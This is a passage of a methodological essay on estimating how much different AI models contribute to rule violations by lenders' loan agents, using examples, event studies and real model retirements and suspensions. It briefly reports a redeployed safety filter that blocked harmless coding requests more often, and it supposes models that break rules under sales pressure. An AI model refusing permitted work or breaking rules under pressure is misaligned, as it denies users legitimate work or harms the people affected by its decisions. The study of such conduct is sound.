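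A lender may also pick a model that suits its own aims. Suppose model B refuses fewer instructions than model A. Switching from A to B adds 10 violations per 1,000 decisions at a lender that presses its agents to approve doubtful loans, but only 1 at an ordinary lender, whose instructions A would seldom have refused. If only lenders that press their agents adopt B, the regression estimate is 10. This is correct for those lenders, but if they make up a fifth of the industry, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. An ordinary lender that relied on the estimate of 10 would greatly overestimate the danger of B.

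### A sales target and a model that arrive together

Suppose a lender has 10 violations per 1,000 decisions with model A, and model B would lower that rate by 2. In July, the lender switches to B and also raises its sales target, which adds 5 violations per 1,000 decisions whichever model it uses.

| | Old sales target | New sales target |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 (April to June) | 15 (never happened) |
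| Model B | 8 (never happened) | 13 (July to September) |

The lender's records contain only two violation rates, 10 under A and 13 under B. If other lenders' rates stay level, the regression estimates that B is worse than A by 3, when it is actually better by 2. If the lender went back to A because of this estimate, its rate would rise to 15.

With many lenders, the error depends on how often the two changes coincide:

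estimated gap = true gap + effect of target × (share of switching lenders that raised targets − share of other lenders that did)

If 60% of the switching lenders and 10% of the others raised their targets, the estimated gap is −2 + 5 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5, and B looks slightly worse than A. Adding more lenders would not reduce this error. It disappears if the two shares are equal, because the period effect then absorbs the higher targets.

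Dated records of targets would also solve the problem if some lenders raised their targets without changing models. But a new chief executive may change many things that nobody records.

### Which firms buy AI

Most research on adoption is about whether firms buy AI at all, not which model they choose. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched OpenAI's accounts to the finances of American public companies. The median buyer of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, had revenue of about $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with about $210 million and 424 employees for other companies. Buyers also tended to have spent more per employee on research, and on selling and administration, in earlier years. Some of the other companies may use other developers' models, so these are not differences between AI users and non-users.

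*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of America's largest listed companies for how far they had adopted AI. In 2025, 11% had integrated it deeply into their business, and two-thirds of these were technology firms. No bank had reached that level, and 85% of banks were at the pilot stage. Among technology firms, but not others, adoption was higher at those with more employees and with a higher market value relative to their assets. Smaller companies use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18% of all firms used AI, compared with 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

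Size and sector change slowly, so the firm effect should absorb most of their influence. Growth is a bigger concern, because the firm effect is constant and can't absorb a trend. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) studied 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, and found that firms that adopted AI had already been growing faster than the rest. A fast-growing lender may be raising its targets and hiring inexperienced staff, in which case its violations could be rising before it adopts a new model.

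Investors may also influence which model a firm chooses. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, reports that who funded a firm predicts its use of AI better than its sector does. If a venture fund presses all its companies to grow quickly and recommends the same model to them, many firms will get new targets and a new model at the same time.

There is less evidence about which firms choose which developer. *Anthropic now has more business customers than OpenAI, according to Ramp data* (2026) reports that 34.4% of Ramp's business customers were paying Anthropic and 32.3% were paying OpenAI. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, said at the time that Anthropic was already ahead in finance, technology and professional services, while OpenAI led elsewhere. A simple comparison of the two developers' models would therefore partly reflect differences between industries. None of these studies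 measured conduct, so they can't show whether firms with worse conduct choose different models.

### Upgrades and changes of supplier

Firms upgrade models more often than they change providers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed.

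Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model rises quickly and then stabilises within weeks. Quick upgrades help the researcher because the developer chooses the release date, so a lender that upgrades at once is probably not responding to its own scandal or sales target. But these upgrades only let the researcher compare versions from one developer. If every user upgrades in the same month, the researcher also needs lenders on other models to estimate the period effect. Comparisons between developers depend on the smaller number of firms that changed supplier, and those firms are more likely to have had their own reasons for changing.

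Ramp's figures don't show clearly how many firms replace one developer with another. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, 79% of Anthropic's customers in January 2026 also paid OpenAI, and about 4% of each developer's customers cancelled each month. Kharazian concluded that firms were adding Anthropic rather than switching to it. The overlap supports this, but the similar cancellation rates are weaker evidence. OpenAI had about twice as many customers, so it lost about twice as many each month, and some of them could have switched to Anthropic.

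A few months later, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Both accounts could be right if firms tend to add a second developer before dropping the first. The months when a firm uses both would be especially valuable for a study of conduct.

In Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Kharazian calls the cost of switching between the two developers' models minimal. Low switching costs give the researcher more movers, but they also make it easier for a lender to change models after a single bad month, so the timing of a change may depend more on the lender's recent troubles.

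### Limits set by suppliers

Suppliers also influence which firms use which models. During the period Demirer and colleagues studied, Amazon and Google sold Anthropic's models through their cloud services, while Microsoft sold OpenAI's. A lender that already used Microsoft's cloud would have found OpenAI's models easier to adopt, regardless of its targets. If the lender stayed with the same cloud, the firm effect would absorb this difference.

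Microsoft later began to sell Anthropic's models too. Lenders don't choose when a cloud provider adds a model, so a researcher could compare Microsoft's customers with other clouds' customers before and after the change. The comparison should include all of Microsoft's customers, not just those that adopted the new models, because those customers chose to adopt them.

Price can create the same timing problem as a sales target. Demirer and colleagues estimate that models with openly available weights cost 87% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. A lender short of money might switch to one of these models and cut its human reviews in the same quarter, and the analysis would then wrongly attribute the drop in reviews to the new model.

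However, firms that use open models do not seem to be economising on AI overall. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) uses customers of platforms that serve many models as a rough proxy for firms that use open ones. In June 2026, these customers' median spending on AI was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that bought AI. They are unusual, so estimates based on them may not apply to ordinary firms. But 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they could link open models to closed ones in the connected set.

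A usage policy can change conduct directly. Suppose the developer of model A requires a person to check every loan that an agent approves, while the developer of model B does not. A lender starts these checks when it adopts model A and stops them when it drops the model, so the regression's estimate of A's effect includes the effect of the checks. That estimate is useful to a lender that would have to follow the same policy, but it overstates how careful the model itself is.

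Enforcement can have the opposite effect. If A's developer closes a lender's account after an unlucky month, the lender's next model will get the credit for the recovery. The developer with the stricter policy would then appear to have the worse model.

Regional limits on where a model is sold matter because regulators differ. If a developer sells a model in only a few countries, the model's record comes entirely from lenders there. The firm effects absorb stable differences in regulation, but not a new rule in one country. The researcher can account for such a rule by estimating a separate period effect for each country, as long as lenders there use more than one model.

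### Several models in one firm

Demirer and colleagues also examined firms that bought models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Nearly all of the widely used models on Azure were OpenAI's, so these figures provide little evidence about firms that use several developers. Ramp reported in May 2026 that 52% of businesses paying either OpenAI or Anthropic paid both.

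Using two models at once can remove the timing problem. If the lender with the new sales target had kept model A for a random half of its applications, it would have recorded 15 violations per 1,000 decisions with A and 13 with B from July to September, which is the correct gap of 2 in B's favour.

But most of the Azure firms with several models gave more than 90% of their use to one, and Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a month and gives 5% of them, or 500, to model B. At a rate of 10 violations per 1,000 decisions, B would commit about 5, and chance would typically move the measured rate by about 4.5 per 1,000, so the researcher would need to pool many such lenders. Staff may also watch a trial more closely than routine work, which would make the new model look better than it is.

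Firms also use different models for different tasks. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, reports that users send light tasks to cheaper, faster models and complex work to premium ones. Different departments may prefer different models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and Kharazian expects its work to go to cheaper, faster models.

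Suppose a lender sends most of its difficult applications to model A and most of its simple ones to model B. In the table, difficult applications make up 80% of A's work and 20% of B's.

| Violations per 1,000 decisions | Simple applications | Difficult applications | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 20 | 17.2 |
| Model B | 8 | 22 | 10.8 |

Model B is worse by 2 on both kinds of application but looks better by 6.4 overall. A separate constant for each firm in each month doesn't correct this, because the two models handle different mixes of applications within the same firm.

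The researcher could compare the models within each kind of application, using a measure of difficulty taken before either model saw the file, but the comparison is only as good as that measure. If the lender assigns applications by a risk score, those just above and just below the cut-off should be nearly alike, so a jump in violations there probably comes from the model. Random assignment would be better, and a lender could try it on a small share of its applications.

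### What a researcher can check

The first thing to check is firms' trends before the change. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens compared firms that adopted AI with similar firms that adopted it later, and used their growth before adoption as a check. The estimated employment gains were larger when they compared adopters with firms that never adopted AI, as one would expect if adopters were going to grow faster anyway.

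A researcher could compare lenders that switched from model A to model B in July with lenders that made the same switch a year later, and check whether the two groups' violation rates were already diverging before July. Like the false arrival date, this check would miss a lender that adopted a new sales target and the new model at the same time.

The researcher should also compare the observed traits of lenders that switched with those of lenders that did not. Recent changes in these traits are more informative than the levels that studies often compare, such as size or profit, because the firm effect already accounts for stable differences in level. If switching lenders had grown by 30% in the previous year and the others by 5%, the researcher should match each switching lender with a non-switching lender that grew at a similar rate.

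The last check is whether firms tend to change models when they change management. Suppose lenders appoint a new chief executive in 4% of all quarters, but in 12% of the quarters in which they change models. The researcher should then estimate the model effects again without the lenders that changed both at once, because their conduct might have changed under any model. If the gap between A and B shrinks sharply, the change of management probably explains much of the original estimate. The same test works for scandals, mergers and new targets, but only when the records include their dates.

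None of these checks reveals whether a lender chose a model to suit its own aims, but purchasing documents might. If a lender's requirements included fewer refusals, the researcher should estimate the effect separately for that lender and others like it, and not apply the result to the rest of the industry.

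## Forced changes of model and before-and-after comparisons

When a developer retires a model, every lender using it has to switch to another, whatever the lender had planned. One lender's scandal or new sales target did not cause the retirement, so any overlap in timing is likely to be chance. A forced switch is therefore the AI counterpart of the sudden deaths of chief executives that Fee and colleagues studied.

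Unlike a chief executive's death, which strikes one firm without warning, a model's retirement affects all its users, usually on a date the developer announced months earlier. Lenders have time to prepare, and none of them can keep the old model to show what would have happened without the switch. The firm also chooses the successor in both cases, so a lender that wants fewer refusals can choose its next model with that in mind.

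### What users do when a developer retires a model

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how applications respond to model retirements by searching the code-sharing site GitHub. The search, covering 2024 to 2026, found 22,555 commits (saved changes to code) in 17,703 projects. Of these commits, 5,139 matched an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down. Two people read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Many of the others only updated a list of models. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so Kim reweighted the results to correct for this.

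An estimated 82% of migrations came after the shutdown. The median migration was 39 days late, and only 55% of the late ones came within three months. A late migration does not necessarily mean that the application had stopped working. The readers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to live systems and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage.

Developers that gave longer notice generally had fewer late migrations. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of its retirements, and 89% of migrations were late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, a service for building agents, only 13% were late. Kim estimates that making the notice 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by about three-quarters. Much of this relationship may come from the Assistants API, whose users had to rewrite code and so had more reason to plan ahead.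 For retirements with two to eight months' notice, the share of late migrations ranged from 59% to 98%, and it was 97% for one OpenAI model with six months' notice.

The amount of work depended on the type of application:

| Type of application | Share of migrations | Median files changed | Median lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents with tools | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieval from stored documents | 8% | 7 | 155 |
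| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

A lender's loan agents would probably belong in the second or third row. If the lender rewrites dozens of lines around the new model, a before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of the new model and the changed scaffold. The opposite problem may be more common. Only 8% of the matched commits changed any prompts, so most applications probably ran the new model on instructions written for the old one.

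Kim's sample doesn't reliably show how often firms migrate late. A bank's code is usually private, and the search could find only commits whose messages named the retired model, so it missed projects that never migrated and those that changed models without naming the old one. Popular projects were as late as obscure ones, but popularity among programmers is a weak indicator of how well a business manages its software. A lender with a compliance department might prepare much earlier. Still, the results are enough reason not to assume that a firm changed models on the day the old one shut down.

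### Successors, late switches and missing controls

Retirements, like voluntary upgrades, mostly allow comparisons between versions from the same developer. Among the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to a different developer and another 16% added a second developer alongside the first. If 1,000 lenders lost a model and behaved like these projects, about 80 would change developer. Those 80 would have chosen to leave, so their reasons for leaving could again affect both their choice of model and their conduct.

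The firms still using a model when its provider retires it may also be unusual. Most firms upgrade sooner, so the remaining users may be careful firms that tested the old model thoroughly or careless ones that never maintain their systems. The estimate applies only to these remaining firms.

Late migration can also distort the comparison. Suppose a lender loses model A on 1 June and installs model B on 10 July. A researcher who dates the switch to 1 June will attribute nearly six weeks without a model to B. During those weeks, staff may handle the applications, or the software may fail without anyone noticing. In about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's readers examined, the program had hidden the error. One dog-breed identification app returned "Golden Retriever" every time. An income check that treated every error as a pass would approve loans without proof of income, for reasons unrelated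 to either model's dispositions.

The researcher could leave out the weeks between the shutdown and the installation, but careful lenders might install the new model sooner, so the timing would again depend on the lender's choice. It is safer to keep every lender in the comparison, date the event by the shutdown, and report the weeks of broken service separately.

Short notice gives lenders less time to change their conduct in advance and produces a sharper switch, but it also disrupts service more. Kim found 25 times as many fixes in the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a typical earlier week. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a long notice period with a movable end date, and commits moving away from it held steady at 23 to 29 a week, with no spike at the shutdown. That retirement would be little use for a before-and-after comparison because users switched gradually.

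Every user of a retired model loses it, so the controls have to be firms using other models. Those firms' violation rates can change for reasons unrelated to the retirement, such as an unannounced update to their model. Retiring many models at once also reduces the number of available controls. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4 and o1, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, so firms using any of the six could not serve as controls for firms using the others.

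### The event study

Suppose some lenders lose model A at the end of June and switch to model B, while others use model C all year. The table gives violations per 1,000 decisions.

| | Before July | From July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders that switched | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Lenders that stayed with C | 30 | 32 | 2 |

The estimated effect of the switch is 8 − 2 = 6. This calculation, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that if the switchers had kept model A, their rate would have risen by 2, to 12 instead of 18, just as the stayers' rate rose by 2.

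The stayers started with three times as many violations, but that alone doesn't bias the estimate. The calculation assumes only parallel trends, meaning that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the switch. The estimate does depend on the choice of scale. If rates instead tend to change by the same percentage, the switchers would have reached only about 10.7 without the switch, and the switch added 7.3.

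An event study repeats this comparison for each month before and after the switch:

y(f, t) = ψ(f) + τ(t) + Σ δ(k) · D(f, t, k) + ε(f, t)

The firm effect ψ, period effect τ and error ε are defined as before. D is 1 if month t is k months from firm f's switch, and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for the stayers. The coefficients δ replace the model effects. The coefficients for months before the switch are called leads, and those from the switch onwards lags. The researcher omits one month, usually the last before the switch, and measures the others against it.

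The same lenders might have these monthly rates:

| | April | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders that switched | 10 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Lenders that stayed with C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Estimated δ | 0 | 0 | omitted | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The three lags still average 6, but the monthly figures suggest that the lasting difference is only 4. The extra 6 violations in July may come from disrupted service, or from instructions that suited model A but not model B. A lender deciding whether to keep B should give more weight to August and September.

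The leads show whether the two groups' trends were parallel before the switch. Neither the leads nor the false arrival date would detect anything else that began in July.

Leads can also reveal anticipation, when firms change their conduct before the event because they know it is coming. Suppose that while testing model B in June, the switchers add human checks, which reduce that month's rate from 10 to 8. With June as the omitted month, every lag would be too high by 2. If the developer announced the retirement in May, the researcher should measure against April. Measuring against the month before the announcement is harder with a year's notice, because other things have more time to change before the shutdown.

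### Lenders that switch in different months

An ordinary regression can badly misestimate the effect of switching models when firms switch at different times and the effect grows after the switch. In the next example, only the model changes. Switching to B adds 2 violations per 1,000 decisions in the first month and 6 in the second, perhaps because staff gradually stop checking its work.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
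|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders that switch in month 2 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Lenders that switch in month 3 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

In month 2 the early switchers' rate rises by 2 while the late switchers' stays the same, which gives the correct estimate of 2. In month 3 the late switchers' rate also rises by 2, but the early switchers' rises by 4 because the effect is still growing. Using the early switchers as controls therefore gives an estimate of −2. A regression with constants for firms and months, and a single coefficient for using model B, averages the two estimates and gives exactly 0, even though the switch raised violations at every lender.

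Estimating separate leads and lags solves this problem if the effect grows the same way at every lender. If it grows differently for early and late switchers, each coefficient, including those on the leads, can still mix in effects from other months. Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham proposed estimating separate leads and lags for each group of firms that switched at the same time, then averaging them with weights based on group size. Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed comparing each group only with firms that had not yet switched or never did. Neither method uses lenders as controls after they have switched.

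By month 3 every lender in the table has switched, so neither method has a control group to show what would have happened that month without model B. The researcher would need some lenders that never switched. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) gives the bias from staggered timing as one reason to study a sudden loss of AI, which affects everyone at once, instead of its gradual adoption.

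### The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The closest AI equivalent to a chief executive's sudden death is Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. to cut off access for all foreign nationals. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for everyone. Its other models, apart from the closely related Mythos 5, stayed available. Access returned on 1 July.

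Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension to study 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was whether a project accepted a proposed code change within seven days. Hua's equation has a constant for each developer and for each day, and it uses the suspension as the baseline for the other phases, much as an event study uses its omitted month.

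Fable 5's share of the 297 developers' code changes fell from 82.3% to 0.9% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%. After access returned, Fable 5's share rose only to 26.9%. Hua kept all 297 developers in the comparison, including those who never went back to Fable 5, so the result does not depend on who chose to return. On average, the acceptance rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

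That figure is the effect of having access to Fable 5, which is smaller than the effect of using it. Access raised Fable 5's share of the work by about 54 percentage points, averaged over the two phases. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives about 2.6 points for each change made with the model, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7. A researcher could use the same correction when some lenders migrate early or late, provided that losing the old model affects violations only by changing which model the lenders use.

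Hua also compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. The developers had no access in either period, so the difference between them and the controls should have stayed the same. The estimated change was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to 1.1. This is consistent with no change, but it is too imprecise to rule out a change larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

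The study is a good template for the design but provides no evidence about misconduct. Its measure of success also had little room to improve, since projects already accepted over 90% of changes before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the person who proposed the change also accepted it 95% of the time. A study of lenders would need an outside auditor, because a lender that approves its own agents' work might overlook the same faults under either model.

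The return of Fable 5 is weaker evidence than its removal because the product and the market were both changing around the same time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Subscribers also faced new limits on how much they could use Fable 5. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers in late June. For lenders, though, even the removal is of limited use, because three days of use before the suspension would rarely be enough to establish a normal violation rate.

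### Bans, cut-offs and outages

Other losses of access were sudden too, but not all of them forced firms to use a different model:

| Event | Who lost access | What replaced the model | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, April 2023 | Users in Italy | Other AI tools, ChatGPT through a workaround, or nothing | Easter fell soon after it began |
| Windsurf's loss of Claude, June 2025 | Users of one coding tool, especially free users | Google's Gemini, or Claude by another route | OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf |
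| US government ban on Anthropic, from February 2026 | Federal agencies, and contractors in their Pentagon work | Often models from OpenAI or Google | A political dispute and several court rulings |
| Service outages | A provider's users, often for hours | A backup model, or nothing | Other online services sometimes failed too |

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, not because of anything Italian firms had done. But Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, note that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and that users could bypass the ban with a VPN. They compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy and three other countries over four working days before and after the ban. Less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to produce some output in the first two working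 days after the ban.

Bonabi and colleagues found almost the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended, and estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and harmed novices most. The studies used different comparison countries, output measures and periods. A longer period can capture slower effects, but it also gives the countries more time to diverge for other reasons.

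Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI fell by about 9% during the ban, relative to those of less exposed firms. All three studies estimate the value of having ChatGPT. They do not compare two models doing the same work, so even a similar study of misconduct would not measure a difference between model effects.

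The loss of Claude at Windsurf came closer to a change of developer. According to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all the capacity it supplied directly for Claude 3 models. Windsurf removed these models from its free plan and cut the price of using Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. But paying users could still get Claude through other suppliers, and free users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. The users who moved to Gemini therefore included people who did not want to pay for Claude or arrange their own access to it.

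The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave the expected takeover as the main reason for the cut-off. A researcher studying Windsurf's conduct therefore could not separate the effects of the change of model from those of the pending sale. For a firm that merely used Windsurf, the timing was much closer to accidental. A developer's withdrawal from a whole country would raise a similar problem, because a new national law might both cause the withdrawal and change how firms there behave.

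The US government's ban on Anthropic is more promising, because it forced some organisations to change developer. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over safeguards on military use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the Pentagon allowed six months to hand over services to another provider. Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that some civilian agencies responded much faster, including the health department, which directed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini.

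When an organization is forced to switch models, the new model may differ from the old one in age as well as developer. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the State Department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in its internal chatbot. Claude's training data ran to June 2025 and GPT-4.1's only to May 2024, so any change in the chatbot's behavior could come from using an older model rather than from a lasting difference between the two developers.

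Contractors might offer a better comparison. Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work, while Anthropic said they could keep it for other projects. Suppose a contractor moves its Pentagon work from Claude to another model and leaves its civilian work on Claude. If violations rise by 5 per 1,000 decisions in the Pentagon work and by 1 in the civilian work, the estimated effect of the switch is 4 per 1,000. Subtracting the civilian change removes the effects of anything that affected the whole contractor, such as new management, but not the effects of a change in how closely the Pentagon supervised its contractors.

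Court rulings make it less clear when the ban ended. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) describes an August ruling against the government-wide measures, which the judge had already halted while the case continued. Some agencies had never acted on the ban or had taken only temporary steps. These agencies may be poor controls, because their officials may have disagreed with the ban or depended more heavily on Claude. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a separate appeals ruling a month later let the Pentagon continue removing Claude. A researcher would therefore need each agency's actual dates of use. Government agencies also lack sales targets, so studying them would provide little evidence of how a model behaves under a lender's incentives.

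Outages are much more frequent. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, lists 709 disruptions that affected software developers, spread across 17 vendors. Financial economists already use outages as natural experiments. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell significantly when ChatGPT was down, and *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used outages to test whether AI improved hedge funds' returns.

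An outage does not always isolate the model. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) mentions a November 2025 failure at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that disrupted many services besides ChatGPT. Some automated work also continues without the model. *AIDA* found that traders created about a third fewer new trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain during OpenAI's outages, but that existing programs traded as usual when any vendor had an outage. AI had probably helped write those programs, but they did not need it to run.

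Most outages allow a comparison only between AI and no AI, but a lender with an automatic backup would switch to another developer's model for a few hours and then back. Kim's results suggest that few projects are ready for this, since only about 3% of the migrations were in code that already sent requests through a layer designed to make models interchangeable. Suppose a lender with a backup had 20 outages of three hours each and handled 50 applications an hour. The backup model would make 3,000 decisions. At a rate of 10 violations per 1,000, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 1.8 per 1,000, so a gap of 6 per 1,000 between the models would be easy to detect but a gap of 2 would not. The lender should compare each outage with the same hours on other days, and it must not hold difficult applications until the usual model returns.

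## When a model's effect depends on the firm

A forced switch or an outage measures the gap between two models only at the firms that go through it, but the additive equation assumes the same gap at every other firm. In the earlier example, the equation predicts that firm 2 would have 36 violations per 1,000 decisions with model B. If firm 2 adopted model B and recorded 48, the prediction would be 12 too low.

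| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 1.61 |
| Firm 2 | 30 | 48 | 18 | 1.63 |

The equation is wrong by 12 because it has no term for an interaction effect, the part of conduct specific to one model in one firm.

### Interactions that a change of scale removes

The last column of the table shows almost no interaction. The odds of a violation are the number of violations divided by the number of decisions without one, so model A's odds at firm 1 are 10 to 990. Switching to model B multiplies the odds by about 1.6 at both firms. A researcher who used the logarithm of the odds as the outcome variable would have predicted firm 2's result almost exactly.

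Järviniemi and colleagues argue for measuring effects on the odds scale. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is a much bigger change in behaviour. Moving from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds. The odds scale also avoids impossible predictions. If a firm had 4 violations with model B, the additive equation would predict −2 with model A.

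Some interactions remain on any scale that counts more violations as worse. Suppose firm 2 had recorded 24 violations with model B instead of 48. Model B would be worse than model A at firm 1 but better at firm 2. Those differences have opposite signs, so no such scale can make them equal. The same is true if firm 1 does better than firm 2 with one model and worse with the other.

If the two models rank in the same order at both firms, and the two firms rank in the same order under both models, some scale will make the table additive. A researcher who tries several scales can therefore make the interaction disappear, so it is better to choose the scale before seeing the results. Data from more firms can test that choice. For a third firm with 100 violations under model A, the additive equation predicts 106 under model B, while a constant odds ratio of 1.6 predicts about 151.

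The best scale for describing a model may differ from the best one for counting harm. If each firm makes 10,000 decisions a month, switching to model B adds 60 violations a month at firm 1 and 180 at firm 2, even though the odds ratio is the same at both. A study should report both the odds ratio and the change in the number of violations.

### What an interaction does to the original question

When the model and the firm interact, the model's share of the misconduct has no single value. Firm 2 with model B has 38 more violations than firm 1 with model A. If the model is changed first and then the firm, the model accounts for 6 of the 38 and the firm for 32. If the firm is changed first, the firm accounts for 20 and the model for 18. Both calculations are correct. They differ because 12 of the violations occur only when firm 2 uses model B, and each calculation assigns those 12 to whichever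 factor is changed second.

The average gap between the models also depends on which firms the study includes. It is 7.2 if nine in ten firms are like firm 1, and 16.8 if nine in ten are like firm 2. Leaving period effects aside, the regression also gives a firm that spent six months of the year on each model about three times as much weight as one that used model B for a single month.

The firms' combined rate also depends on which firm uses which model. Their rates add up to 58 if firm 1 uses A and firm 2 uses B, but to 46 if they swap. The additive equation would give 46 in both cases, so a regulator who relied on it would see no reason to care which firm used the riskier model.

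### A disposition as a response to incentives

The interaction may arise because the two models respond differently to pressure. A model that keeps the rules under an ordinary target and breaks them under a severe one has a stable disposition, but no single constant can describe it. A slope can:

y(f, m, t) = ψ(f) + α(m) + θ(m) · Z(f, t) + τ(t) + ε(f, m, t)

Z measures the strength of one incentive at firm f in period t. The slope θ(m) is the number of extra violations that model m produces when Z rises by one unit. The other terms are the same as before, and the equation omits the controls for brevity.

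In the earlier example, firm 2's sales target was 50% higher than firm 1's, and lowering it to firm 1's level cut violations under model A from 30 to 24. Suppose the same change under model B cuts them from 48 to 30.

| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1, ordinary target | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Firm 2, ordinary target | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Firm 2, high target | 30 | 48 | 18 |

If Z is 0 for the ordinary target and 1 for the high one, the slope is 6 for model A and 18 for model B. When the firms have the same target, the gap between the models is the same at both, so the apparent peculiarity of firm 2 was a response to its target. The new row also counts against the odds scale in this example, because the odds ratio at firm 2 under the ordinary target is only about 1.3, which means the match at 1.6 was a coincidence.

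Firm 2 can remove 18 violations either by lowering the target and keeping model B or by returning to model A and keeping the target. Doing both removes 24, not 36, because 12 of the violations are ones that either change alone would remove.

A model's effect now depends on the level of pressure, so a report of the effect has to state that level. The constant α(B) is 6 if the researcher sets Z to 0 at the ordinary target, but 18 if the researcher sets Z to 0 at the high target. The ranking of models can also change with pressure. Suppose a third model has 4 more violations than A under the ordinary target but does not respond to targets. At firm 2 it would have 28 violations under either target, which is more than A's 24 under the ordinary target but fewer than A's 30 under the high one.

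The researcher can estimate a model's slope only from firms that changed their targets while keeping the same model. Firms that run two models at once allow a stronger comparison. If a firm raises its target, violations might rise by 6 under model A and 18 under model B in the same month. Subtracting one increase from the other removes anything else that affected both models equally and leaves the difference of 12 between the slopes. A separate constant for each firm in each month would absorb the target's shared effect on the models, but not this difference.

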